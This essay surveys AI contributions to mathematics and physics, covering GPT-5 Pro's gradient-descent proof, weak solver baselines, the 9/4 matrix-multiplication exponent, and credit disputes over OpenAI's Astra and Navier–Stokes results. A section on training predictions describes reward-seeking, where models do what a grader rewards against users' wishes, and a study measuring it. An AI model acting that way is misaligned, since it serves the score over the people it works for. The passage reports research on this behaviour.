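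In both fields a correct theorem can mislead readers who overlook one of its assumptions. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 3 per cent of 10,000 test messages. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is between about 1.6 and 4.4 per cent. The inequality assumes that the test messages are independent random samples of the mail the filter will face. If spammers change their wording next month, the inequality will still be correct, but that assumption will no longer hold, and the true error rate may be 20 per cent.

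### GPT-5 Pro and the step size

On 20 August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro a recent paper and asked it to improve the main theorem. He describes the test in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). The paper was about gradient descent, the basic method for reducing a loss:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ)

Here f is the loss and xₖ is the list of weights after k steps. The gradient ∇f(xₖ) gives the direction in which f rises fastest, and how steeply. Each step moves the weights the opposite way, and the step size η controls how far.

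The theorem is about convex, L-smooth functions. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In an L-smooth function, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) prove that when the step size η is at most 1/L, each step of gradient descent lowers the function f by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient. Gradient descent still approaches the minimum for any η below 2/L.

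In *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025) asked which step sizes make the values f(x₀), f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on form a convex sequence, in which no step lowers f by more than the one before. As far as they knew, nobody had studied this question. Once such a curve flattens, it can't drop sharply later, so anyone watching it can safely stop.

The first version of their paper proved that η up to 1/L is enough, and that some functions break the rule when η is above 1.75/L. This left the range between 1/L and 1.75/L open. A small example shows what goes wrong above 1.75/L. Take L = 1 and this function of one number:

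f(x) = x²/2 if x ≥ −0.6

f(x) = −0.6x − 0.18 if x < −0.6

Start at x = 1 and take two steps:

| Step size | Values of x | Values of f(x) | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.125, 0.031 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| 1.8 | 1, −0.8, 0.28 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.039 | 0.2 | 0.261 |

With a step size of 1.8, the first step overshoots the minimum and lowers f only a little, and the second step lowers it more. The sequence of f values is therefore not convex, even though f decreases at every step.

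Bubeck gave the model only the first version and told it not to add any assumptions. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds it answered that η up to 1.5/L is enough, and gave a proof, which he checked. Write gₖ for the gradient at xₖ, Δ for gₖ₊₁ − gₖ, and Dₖ for the drop f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₊₁). The dot in gₖ·Δ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, and ‖Δ‖² is Δ·Δ. The proof uses three standard inequalities:

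Dₖ ≥ η gₖ₊₁·gₖ + ‖Δ‖²/(2L)

Dₖ₊₁ ≤ η gₖ₊₁·gₖ₊₁

−η gₖ·Δ ≥ ‖Δ‖²/L

Subtracting the upper bound on Dₖ₊₁ from the lower bound on Dₖ shows that Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ is at least −η gₖ₊₁·Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2L). Since gₖ₊₁ is gₖ + Δ, this equals −η gₖ·Δ + (1/(2L) − η)‖Δ‖². The remaining inequality turns −η gₖ·Δ into at least ‖Δ‖²/L, so

Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η)‖Δ‖²

The right-hand side is never negative if η is at most 1.5/L, so no drop is larger than the one before.

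The model improved on the bound in the version it had read, but Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani had already posted a revised version with a better one, proving that every η up to 1.75/L works. Le (2025), in *Convexity of Optimization Curves*, calls this characterisation sharp because the counterexamples begin immediately above 1.75/L. The model's contribution was therefore a new proof of a weaker result than the one already posted. Bubeck calls it a more canonical variant of the first version's proof, whereas the revised human proof cleverly weights several inequalities so that terms cancel. He estimates that some experts could have found the model's improvement in hours and that most would have needed a few days.

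Bubeck first presented the result on social media as new mathematics, but the November report lists it under "independent rediscovery of known results", which is the fairer label. He found no sign in the model's reasoning of a web search, which could have turned up the revised paper. According to the report, OpenAI's internal models later derived 1.75/L without seeing the paper. This derivation is weaker evidence of originality unless the models' training data predates the revised version.

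AI's role in this area of mathematics grew quickly. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) describes a later success in optimisation. By August 2026 Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026) had built AutoOPT, which automates much of the research. It searches numerically for the best method, uses language models to look for a formula and a proof, and checks the proof in Lean. People then interpret and write up the result. One method it found reduces the squared length of the gradient at the optimal rate of 1/N⁴ after N steps, so doubling the number of steps cuts the guaranteed bound by a factor of 16.

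### Does the theorem describe training?

The proof that 1.75/L is enough assumes a convex loss, exact gradients and a fixed L. Training a neural network violates all three assumptions.

The loss of a neural network is not convex. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's output, so both lists have the same loss. Averaging the two lists usually gives a much worse network. If the loss were convex, the average could not have a higher loss than the two original lists.

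The gradients are not exact either, because a training program usually estimates each one from a small random batch of examples. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) includes a theorem that if the estimates can be off by a fixed percentage, however small, no step size that depends only on L and that percentage keeps the curve convex for every convex L-smooth function. Suppose estimates can be off by 1 per cent, and the function is so flat that the gradient hardly changes between steps. If the first estimate is 1 per cent too small and the next is 1 per cent too large, the second drop is about 2 per cent larger than the first, so the curve is not convex. A smaller step size doesn't help, because there is always a flatter function.

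L does not stay fixed during training either. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks with exact gradients and a constant step size η, and found that the curvature of the loss, which plays the role of L, tends to rise to about 2/η and then stay near that level. The loss moves up and down over short stretches but keeps falling over longer ones. The theorem about convex functions gives no reason to expect this, since its guarantee covers only step sizes below 2/L.

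The theorem can still be correct and useful despite these limits. It settles the simplest case, so theorists can ask which assumption must be relaxed to explain the real behaviour. But a claim that GPT-5 Pro improved our understanding of how to train neural networks would have needed experiments as well as a proof.

### Weak baselines

In applied mathematics, many AI claims are about speed. Researchers train a network to imitate a standard solver and report that the network is hundreds or thousands of times faster. Checking such a claim means checking the standard solver used as the baseline.

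McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse and two had similar or mixed results. They then checked the 76 against two rules for a fair comparison. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for that equation.

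The equal-accuracy rule matters because a solver can trade accuracy for speed. In a typical two-dimensional flow calculation, making the grid eight times coarser leaves 64 times fewer points and allows eight times fewer time steps, so the solver runs about 512 times faster. If researchers compare a rough network with the slow, precise run that produced its training data, they may credit the network with a speed-up that the solver could also have achieved. McGreivy and Hakim point out that this kind of comparison can make a method look orders of magnitude faster than itself when it is simply run less accurately.

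| Comparison | Articles | Share of the 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline | 60 | 79% |
| Possibly weak | 2 | 3% |
| Strong baseline | 14 | 18% |

McGreivy and Hakim judged the articles themselves, and deciding which methods are efficient takes some judgement. But they counted doubtful cases in the articles' favour and repeated ten of the results with stronger baselines. The stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original in nine of the ten, and it beat the network in seven. One highly cited article reported a 24-fold speed-up on an equation for how a flow carries a substance along, using a baseline with 100 grid points. McGreivy and Hakim chose a method that needed only 13, and it outperformed the network. The networks still won in the other three cases, which shows that the approach can work.

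The articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains, so a very large speed-up was a warning sign. McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that researchers underreported negative results, which would explain why only four articles reported doing worse than the baseline. Even the fair comparisons leave out the computation needed to produce the training data and train the network. Anyone who needs only a few solutions may use more computation with the network than with the solver.

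These counts date from July 2024 and describe an earlier generation of methods. Weather forecasting has since provided a much stronger case. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned model alongside its physics-based one, which is among the best in the world, and reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures. The centre was comparing the new model with a strong baseline that it had built itself. The learned model still depends on the physics-based system to process the observations that each forecast starts from. Strong baselines have probably become easier to produce too, since a researcher who doesn't know the best solver for an equation can ask a coding agent to write and test several. But readers still need to apply both rules to each new claim.

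### From an approximate solution to a proof

A network's output is an approximate solution, and an approximate solution can exist where there is no true one. For example, the equation e^(−x) = 0 has no solution, although at x = 20 the left side is only about two billionths. But some mathematicians start rigorous proofs from approximate solutions. They bound the approximation's error at every point, then show that an error this small is possible only if a true solution lies nearby.

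Computers normally round each number to about 16 digits, and the rounding errors build up. Interval arithmetic accounts for these errors by storing a lower and an upper bound in place of each number. The computer rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value is always between them. The Flyspeck team used this technique for the inequalities in its proof of the Kepler conjecture.

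The whole method fits into a small example. Take the equation

u′(t) = ½ cos(u(t)), with u(0) = 0

for times t from 0 to 1. Let the straight line v(t) = 0.48t stand in for the output of a network, which is also just a formula, only much longer. The line rises at a rate of 0.48, while the equation requires ½ cos(0.48t). One could compare the two at a thousand times, but the error might be larger somewhere in between. Interval arithmetic covers all times at once:

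- t is between 0 and 1, so 0.48t is between 0 and 0.48.
- The cosine is then between 0.886 and 1.
- Half the cosine is between 0.443 and 0.5.
- The line's rate minus the required rate is between −0.02 and 0.037.

So the line never violates the equation by more than 0.037.

Rewriting the equation as an integral helps show that a true solution is nearby. A function u is an exact solution if u(t) equals the integral of ½ cos(u(s)) from s = 0 to t. Putting any function into that integral gives a new function, called its update. If two functions differ by at most d, their cosines also differ by at most d, so their updates differ by at most d/2. Updating the line moves it by at most 0.037, so the next update moves it by at most half of that, the one after by at most a quarter, and so on. These moves add up to at most 0.074, and the functions converge to one that updating doesn't change. That function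 is an exact solution and stays within 0.074 of the line at all times. Splitting the time range into smaller pieces lowers the bound to about 0.016.

For most important equations, including the Navier–Stokes equations of OpenAI's September result, simple updates do not shrink differences in this way. Mathematicians then use the Newton–Kantorovich theorem, which needs three numbers. The first, δ, bounds how much the approximation violates the equation. The second, K, bounds how much a small violation can grow into an error in the solution. The third, G, bounds how quickly the equation's response to small disturbances changes away from the approximation. If K²Gδ is at most ½, a true solution exists within 2Kδ of the approximation. With K = 1,000 and G = 10, δ must be at most 0.00000005.

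Neural networks struggle to meet this condition because they often stop improving long before they reach such accuracy. In September 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities announced networks whose errors on some fluid equations were close to the rounding limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, partly so that proofs of this kind could use them. But a better network only reduces δ. Finding K requires controlling all of the infinitely many possible disturbances, and is usually the hardest part of the proof.

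Work on the Euler equations for fluids without friction shows the difference between an approximation and a proof. In 2022 a group that included Tristan Buckmaster and Javier Gómez-Serrano used a neural network to find an approximate solution that breaks down in finite time, without proving that a true one exists nearby. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou published a proof of such a breakdown in two parts, in 2022 and 2023, starting from an approximation they had computed by more conventional means. A referee of such a proof has to check the analysis on paper, the program and the interval arithmetic, but as with Lander and Parkin's counterexample, it doesn't matter how the approximation was found.

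### What the exponent 9/4 says

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, so a result about how many arithmetic operations matrix multiplication takes sounds practically important. In October and November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.

The exponent describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices. The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n matrices with n³ multiplications, so doubling n requires eight times as many. Quanta Magazine (2021) recounts that in 1969 Volker Strassen tried to prove that two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications, and found a way to multiply them with seven. One can cut each large matrix into four blocks, use his seven products on the blocks, and repeat this inside each block. Each doubling of n then requires seven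 times as many multiplications, which gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81. The extra additions don't affect the exponent. The exponent ω (omega) is the lowest that any method can approach.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, and after decades of work the best upper bound on ω was about 2.371. The only known lower bound was 2, because any method must write down the n² entries of the answer. Alman and Li (2026) noted that researchers often conjectured that ω = 2. In October, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4 but did not give an explicit algorithm. Within weeks, Shpilka (2026) and Pass (2026) each wrote one out, in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* respectively.

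Pass starts from a trick for multiplying polynomials. Suppose one wants the products of a polynomial A with c + 1 others, P₁ to P_{c+1}. Instead, multiply A by the c combinations Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, where z is the variable. If one shifts these c results by the right powers of z and adds them up, everything in the middle cancels, which leaves

A·P₁ − zᶜ·A·P_{c+1}

If c is large enough, the two remaining terms involve different powers of z, so one can read off A·P₁ and then work out the other products one after another. A gap of unused powers remains between the two terms, and OpenAI's idea was to carry part of one more product there. In total, c multiplications do the work of c + 2, with slightly longer polynomials. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and converts the savings into a method like Strassen's, whose exponent can be anything above

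(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, below the old record, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) explains a related version whose smallest case gives 2.74.

The lower bound came on 24 November. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Any method that beat 9/4 could be used to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Companion papers prove that such networks can't be compressed past a certain limit, so no such method exists. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had long doubted that ω = 2 but was still shocked that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2. He had expected that to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer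 science.

An exponent describes how the number of operations grows with n and leaves out constant factors. The upper bound means that for any exponent slightly above 9/4, the number of operations is at most some constant C times that power of n. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", a term for methods that are faster only on impossibly large inputs, because C is enormous. If C were a trillion, for example, a method that takes C × n^(9/4) operations would need fewer than the schoolbook method only when n exceeds 10¹⁶. A matrix of that size has 10³² entries, far more than all the world's computers can store.

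The lower bound is also loose at practical sizes. OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 1,024 the figures are:

| Method or limit | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 1,073,741,824 |
| Strassen's method, all the way down | 282,475,249 |
| Fewest that OpenAI's theorem allows | about 3 million |

The best method for matrices of this size could be anywhere between the last two rows, so engineers learn very little from the theorem about designing faster software.

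The theorem's formal statement, as Maier describes it, counts additions, subtractions and multiplications, gives each the same weight, and requires an exact answer. It leaves out division, which OpenAI's written theorem allows, though Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems such as the real numbers. Real computers round their results and often spend more time fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them. Libraries for training neural networks therefore almost always use the schoolbook method, and the 9/4 result is not a reason for them to change.

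### Predictions about training

Unlike the exponent, which completely answers a mathematical question, theorems about how training shapes a model's behaviour are mainly meant to predict what real models will do. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will score highly and does that, even if users or developers want something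 else.

A toy calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, each of which strengthens whatever helped the model score. If all the updates come from one environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of pleasing the grader are each strengthened 1,000 times. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick is strengthened ten times and the habit still 1,000 times.

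The arithmetic is right, but it rests on the assumptions that the trick and the habit are separate, that each boost is equally strong and that strengthening one doesn't affect the other. In a real model, both depend on the same weights. No proof can show that these simplifications are harmless, so the framework has to make predictions that come true.

Researchers can now measure reward-seeking, though with some difficulty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each checkpoint that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later checkpoints followed the grader more. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning causes reward-seeking, but it doesn't test the prediction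 about variety, because the checkpoints differ in how much training they had. The paper also came out five months before the prediction. A direct test would train copies of one model with equal computing on, say, 1, 10 and 100 kinds of environment, and measure them all the same way. If reward-seeking didn't rise with variety, the framework would be wrong about real models even if all its theorems were correct.

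### When the answer key is wrong

Theoretical physicists often check a calculation by comparing its final result with one they trust. In the November 2025 report, Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. After about five minutes, it replied that there were none beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca knew this was false because he had already worked out the symmetries himself, but a physicist who didn't know the answer might have believed it. After he gave the model the easier case of empty space, he asked his original question again and it answered correctly.

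*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that graders could verify. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Graders at first marked several of its answers wrong, but when they checked, they found that the model was right and the human reference solutions contained errors.

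Benchmark scores also need checking, because a wrong reference answer lowers the score of a model that answers correctly. As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent failures. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reported broken evaluations in September, after experts regraded answers to existing physics benchmarks. Its subtitle describes the leading benchmarks as nearly saturated.

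Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. A model that made the same mistake as the reference solution would still be marked right. That is unlikely if the two worked independently, but it could happen if both relied on the same faulty formula in the literature. *TheoPhysEval* gives some reason to take this risk seriously. It found that, on average, agents' accuracy changed little without web search or background papers, and it takes this as a sign that the models have memorised much of the literature. Graders could guard against shared mistakes by also rechecking a random sample of the answers marked right.

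A correct final answer can also come with a faulty derivation, as happened in First Proof's June round. That may not matter to a physicist who needs one number, but it matters to someone who wants to reuse the method. *TheoPhysEval* acknowledges that AI agents had not yet led a breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite nearly perfect scores on well-defined calculations. Its problems have definite questions and known answers, whereas a physicist doing research first has to find a question worth asking.

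## Did AI companies build on other mathematicians' work without credit?

A company can publish a correct result and still misrepresent where the ideas came from. Mathematicians accused OpenAI of this twice in 2026. In August they objected that the company had played down earlier papers when it announced ten new results. The September dispute, over the Navier–Stokes equations, was harder to settle because it involved unpublished drafts.

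### The ten Astra results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results by an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the release included 249 pages of manuscripts and a Lean proof of every result, none containing `sorry`. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument.

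The announcement originally made a stronger claim, that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Willison (2026) quoted it on the day of the announcement in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Within a week, specialists were disputing the claim and parts of two manuscripts.

One of the two is about how densely equal balls can fill a space of d dimensions. Nobody knows the best packing when d is large, but mathematicians can prove upper limits on its density. The best general limit since 1978 had shrunk like 2^(−0.5991d) as d grew. OpenAI's manuscripts, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, improve this to 2^(−0.6044d). In 1,000 dimensions the new limit is about 40 times lower, leaving aside factors that change more slowly with d.

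According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, and OpenAI presented it as new. Miller accused the company of deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others" and said the pattern "points to research misconduct". The manuscript's introduction cites Miller as one of five mathematicians who found the best packing in 24 dimensions, but it doesn't mention the 2016 paper. The omission supports the complaint about credit but doesn't show intent, because an author may not know of a paper, and a language model can reproduce an argument from its training data without any record of the source.

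The other disputed manuscript answers the question of whether every group is sofic. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finitely many objects can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes. For example, the whole numbers under addition are sofic. On a circle of 1,000 points, each number k from −10 to 10 can stand for a turn of k places. Turning the circle 3 places and then 4 is the same as turning it 7, just as 3 + 4 = 7, and different numbers give different turns. A larger circle can imitate a larger part of the table. For more than 25 years nobody had found a group that wasn't sofic, and Astra constructed one.

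The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, explains how the proof relies on earlier theorems. It supposes that the group is sofic, so that finite networks approximate it, and derives a contradiction:

- Kun had proved that if the networks approximate a group with a rigidity condition called property (T), one can split them, after a tiny change, into pieces that are each very well connected.
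- Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology had proved that an approximation on a single such piece severely restricts any other group whose operations commute with the first group's, meaning that the order in which one applies them doesn't matter.
- Astra found a way to match up the separate pieces and extract one to which Kun and Thom's theorem applies.
- A copy of a group called Thompson's group V, placed in the commuting position, violates the restriction.

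For this result, the fault was mainly in the announcement. Scientific American dates the two earlier papers to 2016 and 2019, so there had been progress within the decade. But the institute writes that OpenAI's manuscript explicitly names both theorems as the principal inputs to this part of the proof. The institute had no reason to be generous to OpenAI, since its own researcher's credit was at stake. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, also thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper. He blamed "the big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible".

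The magazine's headline attributes the charge of misconduct to "experts", but the article quotes only Miller using that word. Fournier-Facio made a milder request, that OpenAI "be held to the same academic standards that we are". OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It promised small updates to the paper that week. It also dropped the sentence about a decade without progress, and the announcement now describes each result as resolving or substantially advancing a long-standing open problem. The correction was justified, but OpenAI's assurance about correctness did not address the criticism, because neither Miller nor Fournier-Facio had said that the theorems were wrong.

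Specialists soon built on the disputed result. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, Kun and Thom strengthened part of the argument, and Fournier-Facio constructed a non-sofic group with further properties.

### Why Lean cannot find a missing citation

Lean's kernel checks only a statement and its proof, and neither records who thought of the steps. If a model copied an argument line by line from a 2016 paper, the kernel would accept it just as it would accept the original authors' version. Programmers can name a source in a comment, but the kernel does not process comments.

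A complete formal proof can even make borrowing harder to spot. The early formal proof of the unit-distance result assumed two theorems by Golod and Shafarevich, so its reliance on their work was visible. A proof with no gaps has to prove such theorems in its own code, where they look like any other lemma.

Finding a missing citation takes the same specialists and literature searches as checking whether a result is new. OpenAI's ten manuscripts got that scrutiny only after the company announced them.

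In an interview with the Chinese newsmagazine 中国新闻周刊 (*数学在被毁灭*, 2026), Stanislav Smirnov, a Fields medallist at the University of Geneva, said that some models had used other people's ideas, including unpublished ones, without crediting those people. He said that a human mathematician who did this would be committing a serious breach of ethics. A model can't be guilty in the way a person can, but the people who publish its work can look for its sources first.

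### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any external force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small portion of fluid. Another equation requires the fluid to be incompressible. Without the viscosity term, these become the Euler equations.

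A solution blows up if the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit within a finite time. A much simpler equation, u′ = u² + f, shows how this can happen. With no force (f = 0) and a starting value of 1, its solution is 1/(1 − t), which is 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99, and undefined at t = 1.

A force makes blowup easier to arrange, because one can choose a solution and then work out which force produces it. For u = 2/(1 − t), the force must be −2/(1 − t)², which itself becomes infinite. The Clay Mathematics Institute rules out such forces by requiring a smooth one, without jumps, kinks or infinities, even in its rates of change. For u = 1/(1 − t) + (1 − t), the force must be −3 − (1 − t)², which only moves from −4 to −3 while u becomes infinite, because the infinite parts of u′ and u² cancel. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a similar cancellation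 in its proof, where the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity grow without limit but leave a smooth force.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem description, which lists four alternatives. Proving any one of them solves the problem:

| Alternative | What one must prove | External force |
|---|---|---|
| A | Smooth solutions always last forever, in unlimited space | None |
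| B | The same, for a fluid that repeats periodically in space | None |
| C | Some smooth starting flow breaks down, in unlimited space | Allowed if smooth |
| D | The same, for a fluid that repeats periodically in space | Allowed if smooth |

OpenAI proved C and D with a force, so it solved the problem as Clay worded it. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly stresses that the force was part of the official problem from the start. But A and B exclude a force, so OpenAI's theorem left open whether a fluid could blow up without one. Scientific American explains that most experts normally write the problem without a force because they assume it doesn't affect whether blowup occurs.

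### Who proved what

Both sides in the September dispute built on a programme by Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they construct infinitely many layers of flow, none of which blows up, and combine them into a flow that does. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so their results did not meet Clay's requirements.

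| Made public | By | Equations | External force |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | A version of Euler | Not smooth |
| 7 September 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Euler | Smooth |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI | Euler | None |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | None |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None |

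OpenAI gives priority for the result on Euler with a force to Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. It claims the result on Navier–Stokes with a force for itself. OpenAI's Lean code proves the Navier–Stokes theorem, although some estimates in the code differ from those in the written paper. Alpöge later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. All the 2026 results relied heavily on AI.

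The November proof for Navier–Stokes also has a Lean formalisation. Tao explains that the proof takes one of the routes experts had expected. Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, then used rigorous estimates to show that an exact solution exists. Tao considers the written version readable in principle but not yet properly written up, whereas the Euler proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu is already readable. The Navier–Stokes result rules out alternative A and, because Clay permits the force to be zero, also proves C. A fluid can therefore blow up without a force, and the difference between Clay's wording and the usual version of the question no longer affects the answer.

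### The week of 1 September

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge, after about a year's work, obtain blowup for Euler with a smooth force |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have been solved, and sets agents to work on all the open ones |
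| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish a proof for Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean proof, and Buckmaster speaks to the company twice |
| 7 September | Shortly before midnight, Buckmaster releases the pair's results and a statement about the calls |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its result |

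Buckmaster's first charge was about timing. In passages quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, he wrote that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt "after information about our work had reached OpenAI". He was also suspicious of OpenAI's choice of approach, because he knew of almost nobody else trying to solve the Clay problem with a smooth force.

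OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted the effort and says it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too". But the company denies copying a strategy. It says it gave all four of Clay's alternatives to separate groups of agents, and put most of its resources into Navier–Stokes after the agents had solved Euler without a force. Trying all four would include the ones with a force, so the choice of route is weaker evidence of copying than Buckmaster thought.

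The rumour was also misleading. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) collects the public posts from those days, including several by Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI. Glazer had heard that in the original version of the rumour, Claude had proved the Navier–Stokes and Hodge problems "true", which for Navier–Stokes would mean that blowup never happens. If OpenAI knew only that, the rumour would have pointed it in the wrong direction. But Buckmaster wrote that Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. Nobody has published what that information was.

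Similarity between the proofs does little to show whether OpenAI used the pair's private work. OpenAI says the proofs "differ significantly", but Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported after a press briefing that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. Both sides had access to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so the agents could have found the method without seeing anything private.

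Buckmaster's claims about how much people had done were better supported. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, had told Alpöge that the model needed "very little human input", but OpenAI's own account describes considerable steering. Its staff chose easier problems as a warm-up, moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pass the best ideas between groups. About 10,000 agents were working at once on the successful attempt, which cost several million dollars. The model was therefore not simply given a problem and left to solve it, though the staff may not have contributed any mathematical ideas.

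### What happened on the calls

The two men also disagree about the calls on 6 September. Buckmaster wrote that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

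Bubeck responds in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* that he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. One idea on the call was for Buckmaster to be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Bubeck thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also says the pair had used Anthropic's internal models for Euler, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words", and said he had made it in response to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press.

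Both accounts include an offer for Buckmaster to write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, which Buckmaster turned down. If the request to remove Alpöge applied only to that paper, OpenAI was deciding who could be an author of its own result, which is different from taking credit for someone else's. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge had also offered the pair "all the academic accolades". No recording or independent account has settled what Bubeck asked for.

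### The drafts in Codex

Buckmaster also raised a concern about data. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, and he asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. The company told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he wrote, "I did not get an answer." He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the drafts, and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

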